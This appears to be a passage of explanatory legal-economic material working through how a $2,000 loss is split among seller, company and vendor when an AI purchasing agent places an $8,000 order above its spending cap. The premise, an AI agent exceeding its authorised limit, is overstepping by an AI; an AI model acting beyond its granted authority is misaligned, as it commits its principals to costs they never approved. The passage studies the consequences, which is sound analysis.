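Suppose the seller ships the $8,000 of goods in Order A, the company has no use for them, and whoever ends up with them can resell them for only $6,000. Ignoring shipping and legal costs, the loss is L = $8,000 − $6,000 = $2,000. The agent exceeded its cap by $3,000, but the loss is smaller because the goods still have resale value.

| Legal result | Seller's loss | Company's loss | Vendor's loss |
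|---|---|---|---|
| The contract is void | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The contract binds the company | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| The contract binds the company, and the vendor is liable up to $500 | $0 | $1,500 | $500 |

If the contract is void, the company returns the goods and owes nothing for them. The seller resells them for $6,000 and is $2,000 worse off than if the order had been valid. Some or all of this may be lost profit. For instance, if the goods cost the seller $5,500, it makes $500 on the resale instead of the $2,500 it expected. A court could still make the company pay the seller the $2,000 if it held the company to a warranty of authority.

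If the contract binds the company, it pays $8,000 for the goods and resells them for $6,000, losing $2,000. Refusing delivery would not reduce the loss, because the seller could resell the goods and claim the $2,000 difference from the company.

In the third case, the company first bears the $2,000 loss and then claims it from the vendor. With a cap of C = $500, the vendor pays the smaller of L and C, which is $500, and the company bears the remaining $1,500. This assumes that the vendor broke a promise, such as one to block orders above $5,000. If a valid disclaimer covers the failure, the vendor pays nothing. Even with a good claim, the company might decide not to pursue it because lawyers could cost more than $500.

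The loss is smaller if the company needed some of the goods. Suppose it would have bought $5,000 worth anyway and can resell the other $3,000 worth at the same 25% discount. It loses $750, and the vendor's $500 would cover two-thirds of that loss instead of a quarter.

The company could avoid most of the loss by noticing the order before the goods leave the warehouse. If the seller agrees to cancel and can still sell the goods to another customer for $8,000, neither loses the $2,000. An automatic alert for any order above the cap might save the company more than it could recover through a claim against the vendor.
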